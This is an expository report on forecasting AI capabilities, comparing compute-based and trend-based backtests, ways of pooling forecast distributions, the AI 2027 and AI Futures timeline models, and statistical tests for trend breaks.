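*How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Owen, 2024) tested how well compute predicts scores when the target model has ten times the compute of the models used for fitting. The average error was about 6 percentage points for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and about 18 points for individual tasks. The error is smaller for the collection because task-specific errors partly cancel. This is also a reason to forecast a broad measure such as ECI instead of a single benchmark.

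Later data support the result for BIG-Bench Hard but show that compute alone is not enough to forecast scores on some other benchmarks. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the same six benchmarks as Pimpale and colleagues, but thousands of models. For each benchmark, they estimated the 98th-percentile score among models with a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted this estimate to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, using four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025.

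On four of the six benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This calibration error averaged 2.2 points across all six, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute. But too many new models scored above the old boundary on competition mathematics and, to a lesser degree, on instruction following.

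A model's release date therefore helps predict its mathematics score even when its compute is known. Zhang and colleagues estimated that, over the whole period, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on mathematics and from 15% to 52% on broad knowledge. Some of that rise may reflect training models of the same size on more data, and hence with more compute, but a forecast based on size alone would have missed all of it.

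They got those estimates by putting model size and release date into a single equation. This is an alternative to averaging two forecasts, and it can capture an interaction between the inputs, such as size becoming more valuable over time. But they fitted the equation to the whole period to describe what had happened, and did not test its forecasts on later models.

The test across periods is also easier than forecasting the frontier, because it predicts only one period ahead, uses the new models' actual compute and leaves out any model whose compute lies outside the range of the earlier data. Its results support the link from compute to capability over a few months, but the test doesn't measure how well a forecaster would have projected compute.

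*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicted how often the highest-compute model in a set would solve a benchmark's problems, using data only from lower-compute models. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute, but unreliable otherwise. If compute grows fourfold a year, it takes a little over three years to grow by a factor of 100. That is a rough upper limit on how far ahead the fitted curve could be useful, and changes in algorithms could make it outdated much sooner.

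### Backtests that use only dates

Date-based forecasts don't need compute data, but they depend heavily on which models the forecaster includes. When METR was preparing *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it first measured nine models from 2023 and 2024. The time horizon doubled about every six months across those nine and two newer models, but about every three months across the 2024 models alone. Over two years, the first rate implies a 16-fold increase and the second a 256-fold increase.

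METR concluded that no extrapolation from so little data would be robust, and measured models going back to GPT-2. Including the older models made the estimate steadier but also gave more weight to a period of slower growth. METR's later doubling times for recent models lie between the two early estimates.

A broader measure is somewhat easier to extrapolate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the general capability scores of frontier models up to September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated scores over the following year. They deliberately chose a difficult cutoff, just before the first reasoning models, and every model that later set a record was a reasoning model. A modest error under those conditions is encouraging for trend forecasts a year ahead, but this is one test at one date, and they didn't score a compute-based forecast for comparison.

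### Combinations that come close

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to predict a language model's accuracy later in training. The network combines the trend in accuracy so far with a possible cause of future accuracy, how well the model predicts individual tokens of text. Across 66 tasks, its average absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve based on loss.

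This is a 44% reduction, but it doesn't measure the gain from combining two forecasts. The network can fit many more shapes than the standard curve, which could account for much of the improvement. It also learned from many training runs, while there is only one history of the AI frontier. And it forecasts progress within a training run, so it doesn't have to account for the invention of new training methods.

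Of these studies, only Pimpale and colleagues score compute-based and date-based forecasts on the same target. None of the studies scores an average of the two, and there seems to be no published backtest that does. The claim that averaging them would improve AI forecasts therefore rests on the mathematics and on results from other fields.

### Why past data rarely separate the two

The close agreement between chain and trend while compute grows steadily also limits what a backtest can show. The estimates of Ho and colleagues show how close the two can be. They modeled capability as

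C = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b rises as algorithms improve. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, then used each estimate to work out how fast b had risen at the frontier. The last two columns below use their estimates to calculate the total yearly gain in capability if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, near its past rate, or only twofold.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain from algorithms | Total gain, compute × 4.5 | Total gain, compute × 2 |
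|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

The three versions imply very different rates of algorithmic progress, with the compute needed for a given capability falling 4-fold to 20-fold a year. But when compute follows its past path, all three forecast a gain of 0.56 to 0.58 units a year, almost the same as the direct trend of 0.55. A backtest on past years therefore could not show which version was right, or whether any of them was better than the trend.

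If compute grew only twofold, the chains would give forecasts of 0.40 to 0.48, clearly below the trend's 0.55. A test therefore needs outcomes from a period when compute growth changed, or from groups of developers whose compute grew at different rates.

### Designing a decisive test

Both forecasts must predict the same measure for the same group of models. METR's time horizon is a poor choice for now, because few models have both a measured horizon and a public compute estimate. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) checked 62 important models released up to August 2026 and found only seven with both. None of the 35 open-weight models had a METR horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed models had no compute estimate, including all the closed 2026 models in the sample.

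Benchmark scores for open-weight models are more practical, since all 35 models had compute estimates. A general capability score built from many benchmarks would be better than any single benchmark because it doesn't saturate. However, results from open-weight models might not apply to the leading closed models.

A backtest also has to use the same measure for the forecast and the outcome. Costa compared seven models on the old and new versions of METR's tasks and found a slope of 1.2 between the logarithms of their time horizons, so a tenfold difference on the old tasks corresponded to about a 16-fold difference on the new ones. A backtest that fits a trend to one version and scores it on the other would count part of the difference between versions as forecast error.

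A backtest should use only the data available at each forecast date, including the compute estimates, which people often revise, and the capability scores, which shift when new benchmarks enter the fit. The compute-chain forecast must also project compute from what was known at the time about spending and chips. It is worth running the chain again with the compute that developers actually used, because comparing the two errors shows how much of the miss came from projecting compute and how much from converting it into capability.

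The tester should fix the forecast lengths in advance, for example at six months, one year and two years, and report the errors for each length separately, because which forecast is better may depend on the length. The forecast periods for each length should not overlap. The six years from January 2021 to the end of 2026 then give twelve six-month errors, six one-year errors and three two-year errors.

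For each length, the results should include the RMSE and bias of the chain, the trend and their equal-weight average, the error correlation, and how often the forecasts bracketed the outcome. The tester should choose the weights and the scale before looking at any outcomes. For a benchmark scored from 0 to 100%, log odds are a better scale than percentage points, because near the ceiling even a poor forecast can miss by only a few points.

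This design would remove the main flaws of the existing studies, but not the shortage of data. If the two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them lowers the RMSE by 13%. A study would need about 50 independent errors for that gain to be significant at the 5% level. It would need about 20 if the correlation were 0, and about 140 if it were 0.8.

The error correlation is no easier to estimate. If twelve pairs of errors gave a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.87. Averaging the two principal-component forecasts would help at some correlations in that range and hurt at others.

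Forecasters can start collecting better data now by publishing a chain forecast, a trend forecast and their average every six months, with the scoring rules fixed beforehand. AI developers may be able to run the test sooner, because they know their own training compute and, as Costa notes, their internal records may be much denser than the public ones.

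## How published AI forecasts have merged several models

A published AI forecast usually gives a range of dates for a milestone, such as the first AI that can do all of a company's coding. Merging two forecasts means combining their probability distributions, and the method used to combine them can change the result as much as the weight given to each forecast.

Whitfill and colleagues forecast that AI would complete one-month tasks in 2029 if the simple trend continued, and in 2033 if compute growth slowed. Suppose each forecast is a normal distribution centered on the start of its year, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years (an invented figure), and the two are weighted equally.

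### Three ways to combine two distributions

A linear pool averages the probabilities, as with the economic models. The 2029 forecast gives a 25% chance that the milestone arrives by the start of 2028 and the 2033 forecast gives almost no chance, so the pool gives 13%.

A *logarithmic pool* multiplies the two probability densities, after raising each to the power of its weight:

pooled density ∝ p₁(x)^w × p₂(x)^(1−w)

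The forecaster then rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. A date gets a high probability only if it is reasonably likely under both forecasts.

*Quantile averaging* combines dates instead of probabilities. The forecaster takes the date by which each forecast gives a 10% chance of arrival, averages the two dates, and does the same for every other percentage.

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Peaks | 10th to 90th percentile | Chance by start of 2028 |
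|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2031 | 2.5 years | Near 2029 and 2033 | 2027.7 to 2034.3 | 13% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2031 | 1.5 years | 2031 | 2029.1 to 2032.9 | 2% |
| Quantile averaging | 2031 | 1.5 years | 2031 | 2029.1 to 2032.9 | 2% |

The gap between the centers widens the linear pool, whose variance is 1.5² + 2² = 6.25. An equal-weight pool of two normal distributions has two peaks whenever their centers are more than two standard deviations (here, three years) apart. In this pool, the density at 2031 is about a fifth lower than at the peaks.

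The other two methods give the same result here only because both forecasts have the same width. If the 2029 forecast had a standard deviation of 1 year and the 2033 forecast had a standard deviation of 3 years, quantile averaging would still give a mean of 2031, with a standard deviation of 2 years. The logarithmic pool gives more weight to the narrower forecast, so it would give a mean of 2029.4 and a standard deviation of 1.3 years, which is a poor result if the narrower forecast is merely overconfident.

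Extreme forecasts also affect the methods differently. If one forecast gives a date zero probability, the logarithmic pool does too, regardless of the other forecast. Quantile averaging has trouble with long tails. For example, a model that gives a 20% chance that the milestone never arrives has no 90th percentile to average.

### Rival accounts and noisy readings

A linear pool, also called a *mixture*, suits forecasts based on competing assumptions. The 2033 date is later than the 2029 date because it is based on slower compute growth. If only one of their assumptions can be right, there is no particular reason to expect the midpoint, 2031, and the weight on 2033 should be the probability of a slowdown.

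Quantile averaging suits two noisy estimates of the same quantity, such as trend lines fitted to slightly different data. If their errors are unbiased, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years each and a correlation of 0.5, the error in the average of the two centers has a standard deviation of about 1.3 years. A combined forecast with a standard deviation of 1.5 years is therefore slightly too wide, and one with a standard deviation of 2.5 years is much too wide.

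A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that a linear pool, or weighted average, of differing, well-calibrated forecasts is not well calibrated. Suppose a milestone has an even chance of arriving this year, and two forecasters see independent clues that are each right 80% of the time. Each forecaster says 80% or 20% and is well calibrated. When both say 80%, their average is also 80%, but the milestone arrives 94% of the time.

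Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) compared linear pools with quantile averages on a survey of American economic forecasters, who predicted growth and inflation and had long records for both. Quantile averaging did better both when the linear pool was overconfident and when it was underconfident. A linear pool is wider than a quantile average, and the extra width is more useful when the individual forecasts are too narrow, as AI forecasts may well be.

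The statistician Jacob Steinhardt advises forecasters to treat each method's result as a distribution and combine the distributions in a mixture. *Forecasting*, a chapter in a textbook from the French AI safety center CeSIA, teaches this with an invented example. In it, recent history suggests 3 to 4 years between major breakthroughs, the trend in compute suggests 1.5 to 2, and a combined model might predict 2 to 3, with wider intervals.

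If each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, an equal-weight mixture of the two forecasts gives at most a 10% chance of a value between 2 and 3 years, because neither forecast puts much probability there. The middle of the mixture may therefore be its least likely part. Averaging the quantiles instead gives a range of 2.25 to 3 years, which is much closer to the textbook's answer.

### Cotra's anchors and Epoch AI's weights

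Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on *biological anchors* is an early example of a weighted AI forecast. Cotra used six hypotheses about how much computation is needed to train transformative AI, ranging from the amount a human brain does between birth and adulthood to all the computation in evolutionary history. She weighted the hypotheses by judgment and combined them with projections of algorithmic progress, hardware prices and spending. According to CeSIA, the result was roughly an even chance of transformative AI by 2055.

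All six hypotheses used the same projections, so this was a single compute-based model that mixed hypotheses only at its last step, the estimate of how much compute AI would need. The mixture accounted for uncertainty in that estimate, but it couldn't reduce an error in how fast effective compute would grow. Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues later estimated a doubling time of about eight months for language models. Over a decade, efficiency would improve 16-fold if it doubled every two and a half years, and more than 30,000-fold if it doubled every eight months.

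Cotra's 2022 update moved the median to about 2040, a much larger change than most choices of weights could have made. Tom Davidson's later model took its compute requirement from the same approach and originally gave 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms.

In 2023, Epoch AI staff reviewed the published timeline models and rated how much they trusted each one. Among models based on the causes of AI progress, they rated Cotra's highest, with a median forecast of 2052. Among models based on base rates, they preferred an earlier model by Davidson, with a median forecast after 2100. When two models are half a century apart, the combined forecast depends largely on the weight given to each. Staff used their own judgment to set these weights because no model had a track record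 to score.

### The two models behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI becomes superhuman during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the two models used for the scenario's forecast of when AI would automate coding. The milestone was a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

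The *time-horizon-extension* model extends METR's time-horizon trend until AI reaches the horizon a superhuman coder would need. The *benchmarks-and-gaps* model first extrapolates RE-Bench scores until AI does about as well as the best human could. It then adds time for what the benchmark leaves out, such as large codebases, vague instructions and several interacting projects.

| Forecaster | Time-horizon-extension | Benchmarks-and-gaps | Final forecast |
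|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch (three professional forecasters) | None | 2032 | 2033 |

These figures are medians. The final forecasts also account for influences outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. Lifland puts "significantly more weight" on benchmarks-and-gaps because it models the gaps explicitly, but gives no number. No pair of positive weights could produce the final forecasts, because the median of a linear pool lies between the medians of its parts, and all three final medians are later than the median of every model that went into them. Judgment about outside factors moved the forecasts more than any weighting could have.

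Both models also used METR's horizon trend, the same assumptions about whether doublings would get faster, and similar estimates of how much AI would speed up its own development. The largest gap in Lifland's version of benchmarks-and-gaps, 18 months for time horizon, came from the same METR data that the other model used.

A month after publication, Lifland revised both models in response to outside criticism. The median moved 18 months later in one model, from August 2027 to February 2029, and 15 months later in the other, from December 2028 to March 2030. Each shift was about as large as the original 16-month gap between the two medians. The largest change corrected how the models treated diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to one forecast and 8 to the other. Averaging the original forecasts would have kept nearly all of this error because both models shared it.

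We can't yet score either model on the superhuman coder's arrival date. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) instead checked the scenario's measurable predictions and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, their preliminary estimate was 75%. These figures test the scenario, not how well Lifland and Jurkovic combined their two models. The scenario's date was close to what its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected when the team began writing.

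### One model that uses both kinds of data

AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced the two models in December 2025 with a single one, the AI Futures Model. It forecasts the arrival of an *Automated Coder*, an AI that can replace all of a leading AI company's coding staff.

The model uses effective compute as its common scale. The forecaster estimates the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, then converts that horizon into an effective compute requirement using the relationship between the two. The model projects compute, staff and the effect of AI on research until effective compute reaches the requirement. It repeats this many times with different parameter values to produce a distribution of arrival dates.

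A simplified version of the joint model, using the assumptions from the start of this report, shows how it differs from averaging. Suppose an Automated Coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, 50 times the current 40 hours. If the horizon grows sixfold for each tenfold increase in effective compute, reaching it requires about 2.2 tenfold increases. That would take 2.2 years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and 3.1 years if it grows fivefold. A direct trend with a 3.6-month doubling time gives 1.7 years in both cases. Averaging the two forecasts would therefore include only part of the 0.9-year delay from slower compute growth, while the joint model includes all of it.

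That is an advantage if the slowdown is well supported and the relationship between compute and horizon is right. A joint model can also include interactions, such as AI speeding up its own research, which averaging the outputs of two separate models can't capture if neither model contains them.

Separate models offer some protection against each other's mistakes if those mistakes are different, whereas one structural mistake in a joint model can affect every simulation. Separate models also let readers see where two methods disagree, which a joint model can hide in its parameters. AI Futures Project's forecast moved by about five years when it replaced the AI 2027 models with the joint model. With median parameters, the forecast date for a superhuman coder changed from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before that milestone.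 Parameter updates, slower growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of experimental compute each added about one year.

Lifland and Kokotajlo again adjusted the model's result by judgment. Lifland moved the median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. He justified the allowance for mistakes partly by pointing to the AI 2027 forecast, where an estimate of 2030 based on judgment had come to look better than the model's December 2028. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened both tails. They also gave some weight to other methods, such as extending AI revenue until it exceeds the rest of the economy, but did not say how much.

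### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and some greatly affect its forecasts. Changing the assumption about how much harder or easier each doubling of time horizon is than the last can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa points this out in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which presents an alternative model with eight parameters.

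Kwa drops time horizon entirely. The model's two main equations are

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is algorithmic efficiency, C is compute, L is human labor and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can automate. E is the effective compute at which f reaches one half, and a higher v means that f rises faster with effective compute. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the remaining ones, so L/(1 − f) grows and algorithms improve faster. The parameter α sets the returns to labor, ζ sets the returns to compute, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

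Kwa made several deliberately cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates all the research and that tasks can't substitute for one another. Even so, the median date for 99% automation was 2032. The dates were much more sensitive to β and v than to the other parameters.

This checks a complex model rather than merging two models. Kwa concluded that the larger model's results were fairly robust to simplification. That is useful evidence about the 33 parameters, but weaker evidence that the dates are right, because the smaller model keeps much of the larger one's structure and takes its inputs from "educated guesses" and other timeline models.

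METR also says that a backtest probably isn't feasible. AI automated very little research before 2025, so older data contain almost none of the effect that the model describes. This also makes it hard to use past errors to decide how to weight this model against a direct trend.

### Back to several methods in 2026

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes changes to the AI Futures Model's parameters after time horizons grew quickly in early 2026. Kokotajlo shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5. The measured trend supports these shorter doubling times. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, but this was a judgment based on how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6.

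In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) went back to combining several methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimate the Automated Coder's compute requirement in three ways, using time horizon, AI companies' revenue, and *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They run the joint model separately with each estimate and combine the resulting dates in a weighted mixture.

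A simplified version of the uplift method uses three of Kokotajlo's estimates: that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the speedup minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The speedup minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the forecast for an Automated Coder is May 2028.

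Each author chose weights for the mixture. They gave uplift the most weight because the level of uplift needed for an Automated Coder is clearer than the level of revenue or time horizon, and because uplift seems to grow more regularly with effective compute. They recognize that time horizon is easier to measure. To estimate current uplift, Kokotajlo had to reconcile a METR study that found 1.04- to 1.2-fold uplift with an Anthropic staff survey that found fourfold.

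All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. The similarity also makes the weights less important. But the methods share the same joint model, and the same person chose the parameters for all of them. If that model's effective compute grows too slowly, all three dates are too late. AI Futures Project acknowledges in a footnote that its authors may have unconsciously chosen parameters that fit their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did look at the simplified uplift model's results before choosing its parameters.

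After adding their own adjustments, the three authors published these dates for an Automated Coder:

| Author | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland, Halstead and Kokotajlo did not merge their forecasts into one. Lifland gives a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, Halstead 60% and Kokotajlo just under 90%, so an equal-weight linear pool would give about two-thirds. Averaging their quantiles would put the 90th percentile for its arrival around 2050, a date that depends heavily on the length of Lifland's tail.

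In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for a later milestone had not moved closer together, and Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". The two forecasters use the same model and much the same evidence, so they disagree largely because of parameters and adjustments that the data don't determine.

### What happened when the model was surprised

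METR's October assessment of Anthropic was hard to reconcile with the model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the assessment implied AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as before. They report that less than three months earlier, even the distribution most favorable to fast progress had given a probability of under 4% to a speedup that large by November 2026.

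A linear pool of the authors' model distributions would also have given the event less than 4%, because a pool can't give an event a higher probability than its highest component. The 1.7 is an estimate from uncertain evidence, so it does not prove the model was wrong. But the authors treated it as a large surprise and began looking for what they had missed.

They responded in two ways. First, they kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by the estimated amount. A joint model makes this easy because each simulation contains both the speedup and the later milestones. Someone averaging separate models could do a cruder version by multiplying each model's weight by the probability it gave to the new observation and rescaling the weights to sum to 1. If two equally weighted models gave it 4% and 1%, their new weights would be 0.8 and 0.2.

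They also compared the filtered model with simpler extrapolations. The milestone was a *superhuman AI researcher*, an AI good enough to replace all of a company's human researchers.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Joint model, keeping histories with a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) | July or September 2027 |
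| Trend in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date, partly because it includes further acceleration from automation. The date becomes later when the authors also require the speedup in May 2026 to be only 1.2-fold. These results depend on a small and unusual set of simulations. If the model missed the speedup because its structure is wrong, filtering may select simulations that match the observation for the wrong reasons. The authors tested several explanations for why the model missed the speedup but reached no strong conclusion.

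All of the forecasters now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Several of the simple trends also use evidence about Anthropic, so the methods that agree are again less independent than their number suggests.

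### The objection to judgmental weights

A forecaster who chooses the weights can pick ones that produce a date they already believed. The history of AI 2027 gives this objection some force. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the timelines forecast came fairly late in the project, when changing the scenario's dates would have taken a lot of work. The forecast was mainly meant to explain the team's reasoning, and the team didn't simply copy its result into the story.

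A forecaster's prior views can influence a combined forecast through the weights, but other choices often matter more. Changing a parameter can move the date much further, as Kwa's example of 2028 to 2049 shows, and so can adjusting the result afterward. Equal weights would remove one choice and would be a reasonable default, given their record in other fields, but the forecaster would still decide which models to include and what goes into each one.

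Defenders of judgment reply that there is too little evidence to do without it, as Lifland and Jurkovic say in a note added to their forecast. There are no past Automated Coders from which to estimate weights, and a forecaster who refused to choose a requirement for one could not forecast its arrival. Writing the choices down at least exposes them to criticism. Outsiders found mistakes in the AI 2027 models that moved the dates by more than a year, which would have been hard to do if the forecasters had given only an unexplained guess.

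Forecasters can also change their minds because of a written model, rather than only using it to confirm what they already believe. In December 2025, Kokotajlo intuitively expected earlier dates than the model gave but mostly followed the model. Later evidence suggests the earlier dates may have been more accurate.

The AI Futures Project publishes its model's results alongside the authors' adjusted forecasts, so readers will eventually be able to see whether the authors' judgment improved accuracy. For example, Lifland's adjustments in 2025 moved the forecasts later, which will have made them less accurate if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027.

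## Testing whether a gap between the forecasts means the trend has broken

For the end of 2028, the compute chain in the opening example gives 1,800 hours and the direct trend gives 5,100. A gap like this could be a warning that compute growth is about to slow, if the chain allows for the slowdown and the trend doesn't. It could also be ordinary disagreement between two imprecise methods. A forecaster can look into this now by comparing the gap with those the same two methods normally produce.

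The outcome at the end of 2028 will show whether the trend forecast, the chain forecast or both were wrong. Today's gap between them can't show this, because it is the same in every case. If the horizon is 1,700 hours, the trend was too high by a factor of three and the chain was nearly right, as one would expect after a compute slowdown. If it is 5,000 hours, the trend held and one of the chain's links was wrong. If it is 20,000 hours, both forecasts were too low.

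That evidence arrives late, and a single outcome can mislead. For example, METR's horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so uncertain that measurement error alone could explain a forecast being off by a factor of two. Forecasters can get evidence sooner by using the same methods to forecast a nearer date, such as mid-2027, and scoring those forecasts first.

### How wide a gap is normal

The gap equals the difference between the two forecasts' errors. If nothing has changed and both forecasts are unbiased, its variance is

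variance of the gap = s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂

Using the earlier typical errors of 0.3 and 0.4 in log10 units and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the gap is 0.09 + 0.16 − 0.12 = 0.13. The standard deviation is 0.36, so two standard deviations are 0.72, or a factor of 5.3. If the errors follow a bell curve, the gap will be wider than this less than 5% of the time.

| Error correlation r | Standard deviation of the gap | Two standard deviations, as a factor | RMSE of the equal-weight average |
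|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 5.3 | 0.304 |
| 0.75 | 0.26 | 3.4 | 0.328 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 2.3 | 0.341 |

As the correlation between the two forecasts' errors rises, averaging cancels less of the error, but a wide gap becomes stronger evidence that the trend has broken, because it is less likely to arise by chance. The 2028 forecasts differ by a factor of 2.8. A gap at least that wide would occur about one time in five at a correlation of 0.5, and about one time in 70 at 0.9.

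This comparison is fair only if the forecaster makes both forecasts by the same rules every time. In the opening example, the chain and the trend disagree because they were fitted to different periods, so their gap doesn't indicate whether a slowdown is coming, even if it looks unusual in the table. Since the chain's links add up on a log scale, a forecaster can check how much of a gap comes from a new compute projection and how much from a choice of data or conversion factor.

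A forecaster who regularly publishes both forecasts can calculate the usual gap and its standard deviation from past gaps, without knowing s₁, s₂ or r and without waiting for any outcomes. The past gaps should come from forecasts that looked equally far ahead, because the gap normally widens with distance. The threshold should also be higher when there are few past gaps. With eight independent past gaps, a threshold about 2.5 standard deviations from the usual gap gives 5% false alarms.

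### From a gap to a probability of a break

An unusual gap doesn't by itself make a break likely, because breaks may be rarer than unusual gaps. Bayes' rule takes this into account:

odds of a break after seeing the gap = odds before × (probability of this gap with a break / probability of this gap without one)

Suppose that one forecast date in ten comes just before a compute slowdown, and that the slowdown moves the chain's forecast a factor of four below the trend's, plus the usual noise. The forecaster raises an alarm whenever the gap exceeds two standard deviations in either direction. Over 1,000 forecast dates, the expected results are:

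| | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdowns that raise an alarm, out of 100 | 37 | 90 |
| False alarms, out of 900 dates without a slowdown | 41 | 41 |
| Probability of a slowdown after an alarm | 47% | 69% |
| Probability of a slowdown without an alarm | 7% | 1% |

At a correlation of 0.5, more than half of the alarms are false, and the forecaster misses 63 of the 100 slowdowns. If the forecaster counts only gaps in which the chain gives the lower forecast, the number of false alarms halves. The probability of a slowdown after an alarm then rises to 64% at a correlation of 0.5 and 81% at 0.9.

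The exact size of the gap is more informative than whether it triggers the alarm. Suppose the two forecasts came from consistent methods and the chain's forecast is lower by a factor of 2.8. At a correlation of 0.5, a gap of this size is twice as probable with a slowdown as without one, which raises the probability of a slowdown from 10% to 18%. At a correlation of 0.9, it is about 15 times as probable, which raises the probability of a slowdown from 10% to 62%. In this example, a gap of less than a factor of two is evidence against a slowdown, because a slowdown would usually have produced a larger gap.

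The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. Someone who checks ten independent gaps, each with a 4.6% chance of a false alarm, has a 37% chance of at least one. Monthly forecasts overlap heavily, so twelve monthly checks are less likely to produce a false alarm than twelve independent ones, but more likely than a single yearly check.

### What a gap cannot show

A break that shifts both forecasts' errors by the same amount leaves the gap between them unchanged. Economic forecasters often face such breaks. Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*, point out that most forecasts fail in the same direction when a break comes unexpectedly during the forecast period. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 was probably such a break in AI. Agreement between the chain and the trend is therefore not evidence that no new training method has arrived.

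Disagreement among forecasters is an imperfect measure of how uncertain the future is, because people can give similar best guesses while each thinks the guess could be far off. *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1987) used an American survey that asked the same people for single forecasts of inflation and output growth and for probabilities of different outcomes. The spread of the single forecasts tended to understate the uncertainty in the probabilities.

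Lahiri and Sheng later expressed uncertainty as the sum of disagreement among forecasters and the variance of the shocks that affect them all. How well disagreement tracks uncertainty therefore depends on how stable conditions are and how far ahead people forecast. Elliott uses the same split to explain why forecasts often cluster on one side of the outcome. Even if they are spread evenly around the best possible forecast, an unforeseeable shock can move the outcome away from all of them.

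The earlier model of shared and own errors shows how large the understatement can be. With a shared error of 0.25 and own errors of 0.25 and 0.15, the gap and the error of the equal-weight average both have a standard deviation of 0.29. If the shared error doubles to 0.5, the standard deviation of the average's error rises to 0.52, but that of the gap stays at 0.29.

The gap also doesn't show which forecast is wrong. In normal times, the optimal weights give a rough answer. With typical errors of 0.3 and 0.4 and a correlation of 0.5, the better forecast accounts for 23% of the gap on average and the weaker one for 77%. But these shares are based on errors made before any break. Hendry and Clements show that a break can reverse which forecast is more accurate, so a forecaster who blames the usually weaker one could be ignoring the forecast that has picked up the change.

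### Break tests with ten to twenty data points

A forecaster can also test for a break in the capability data themselves. The *Chow test* compares one straight line through all the data with separate lines before and after a chosen date:

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 4)]

S is the sum of squared residuals around the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the two lines fitted separately, and n is the number of data points. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. To be significant at the 5% level, the split must reduce the sum of squared residuals by at least 53% with 12 data points, or 31% with 20.

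Those thresholds assume that the forecaster chose the date without looking at the capability data, for instance because a developer had announced a spending cut. Someone who looks at the chart and tests the most suspicious date will too often find a break that isn't there. An *unknown-date test* calculates the statistic at every plausible date and compares the largest value with a stricter threshold. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) gives an example with seven parameters in which the statistic must exceed 26.7 to be significant at the 1% level, compared with 18.5 for a date fixed in advance.

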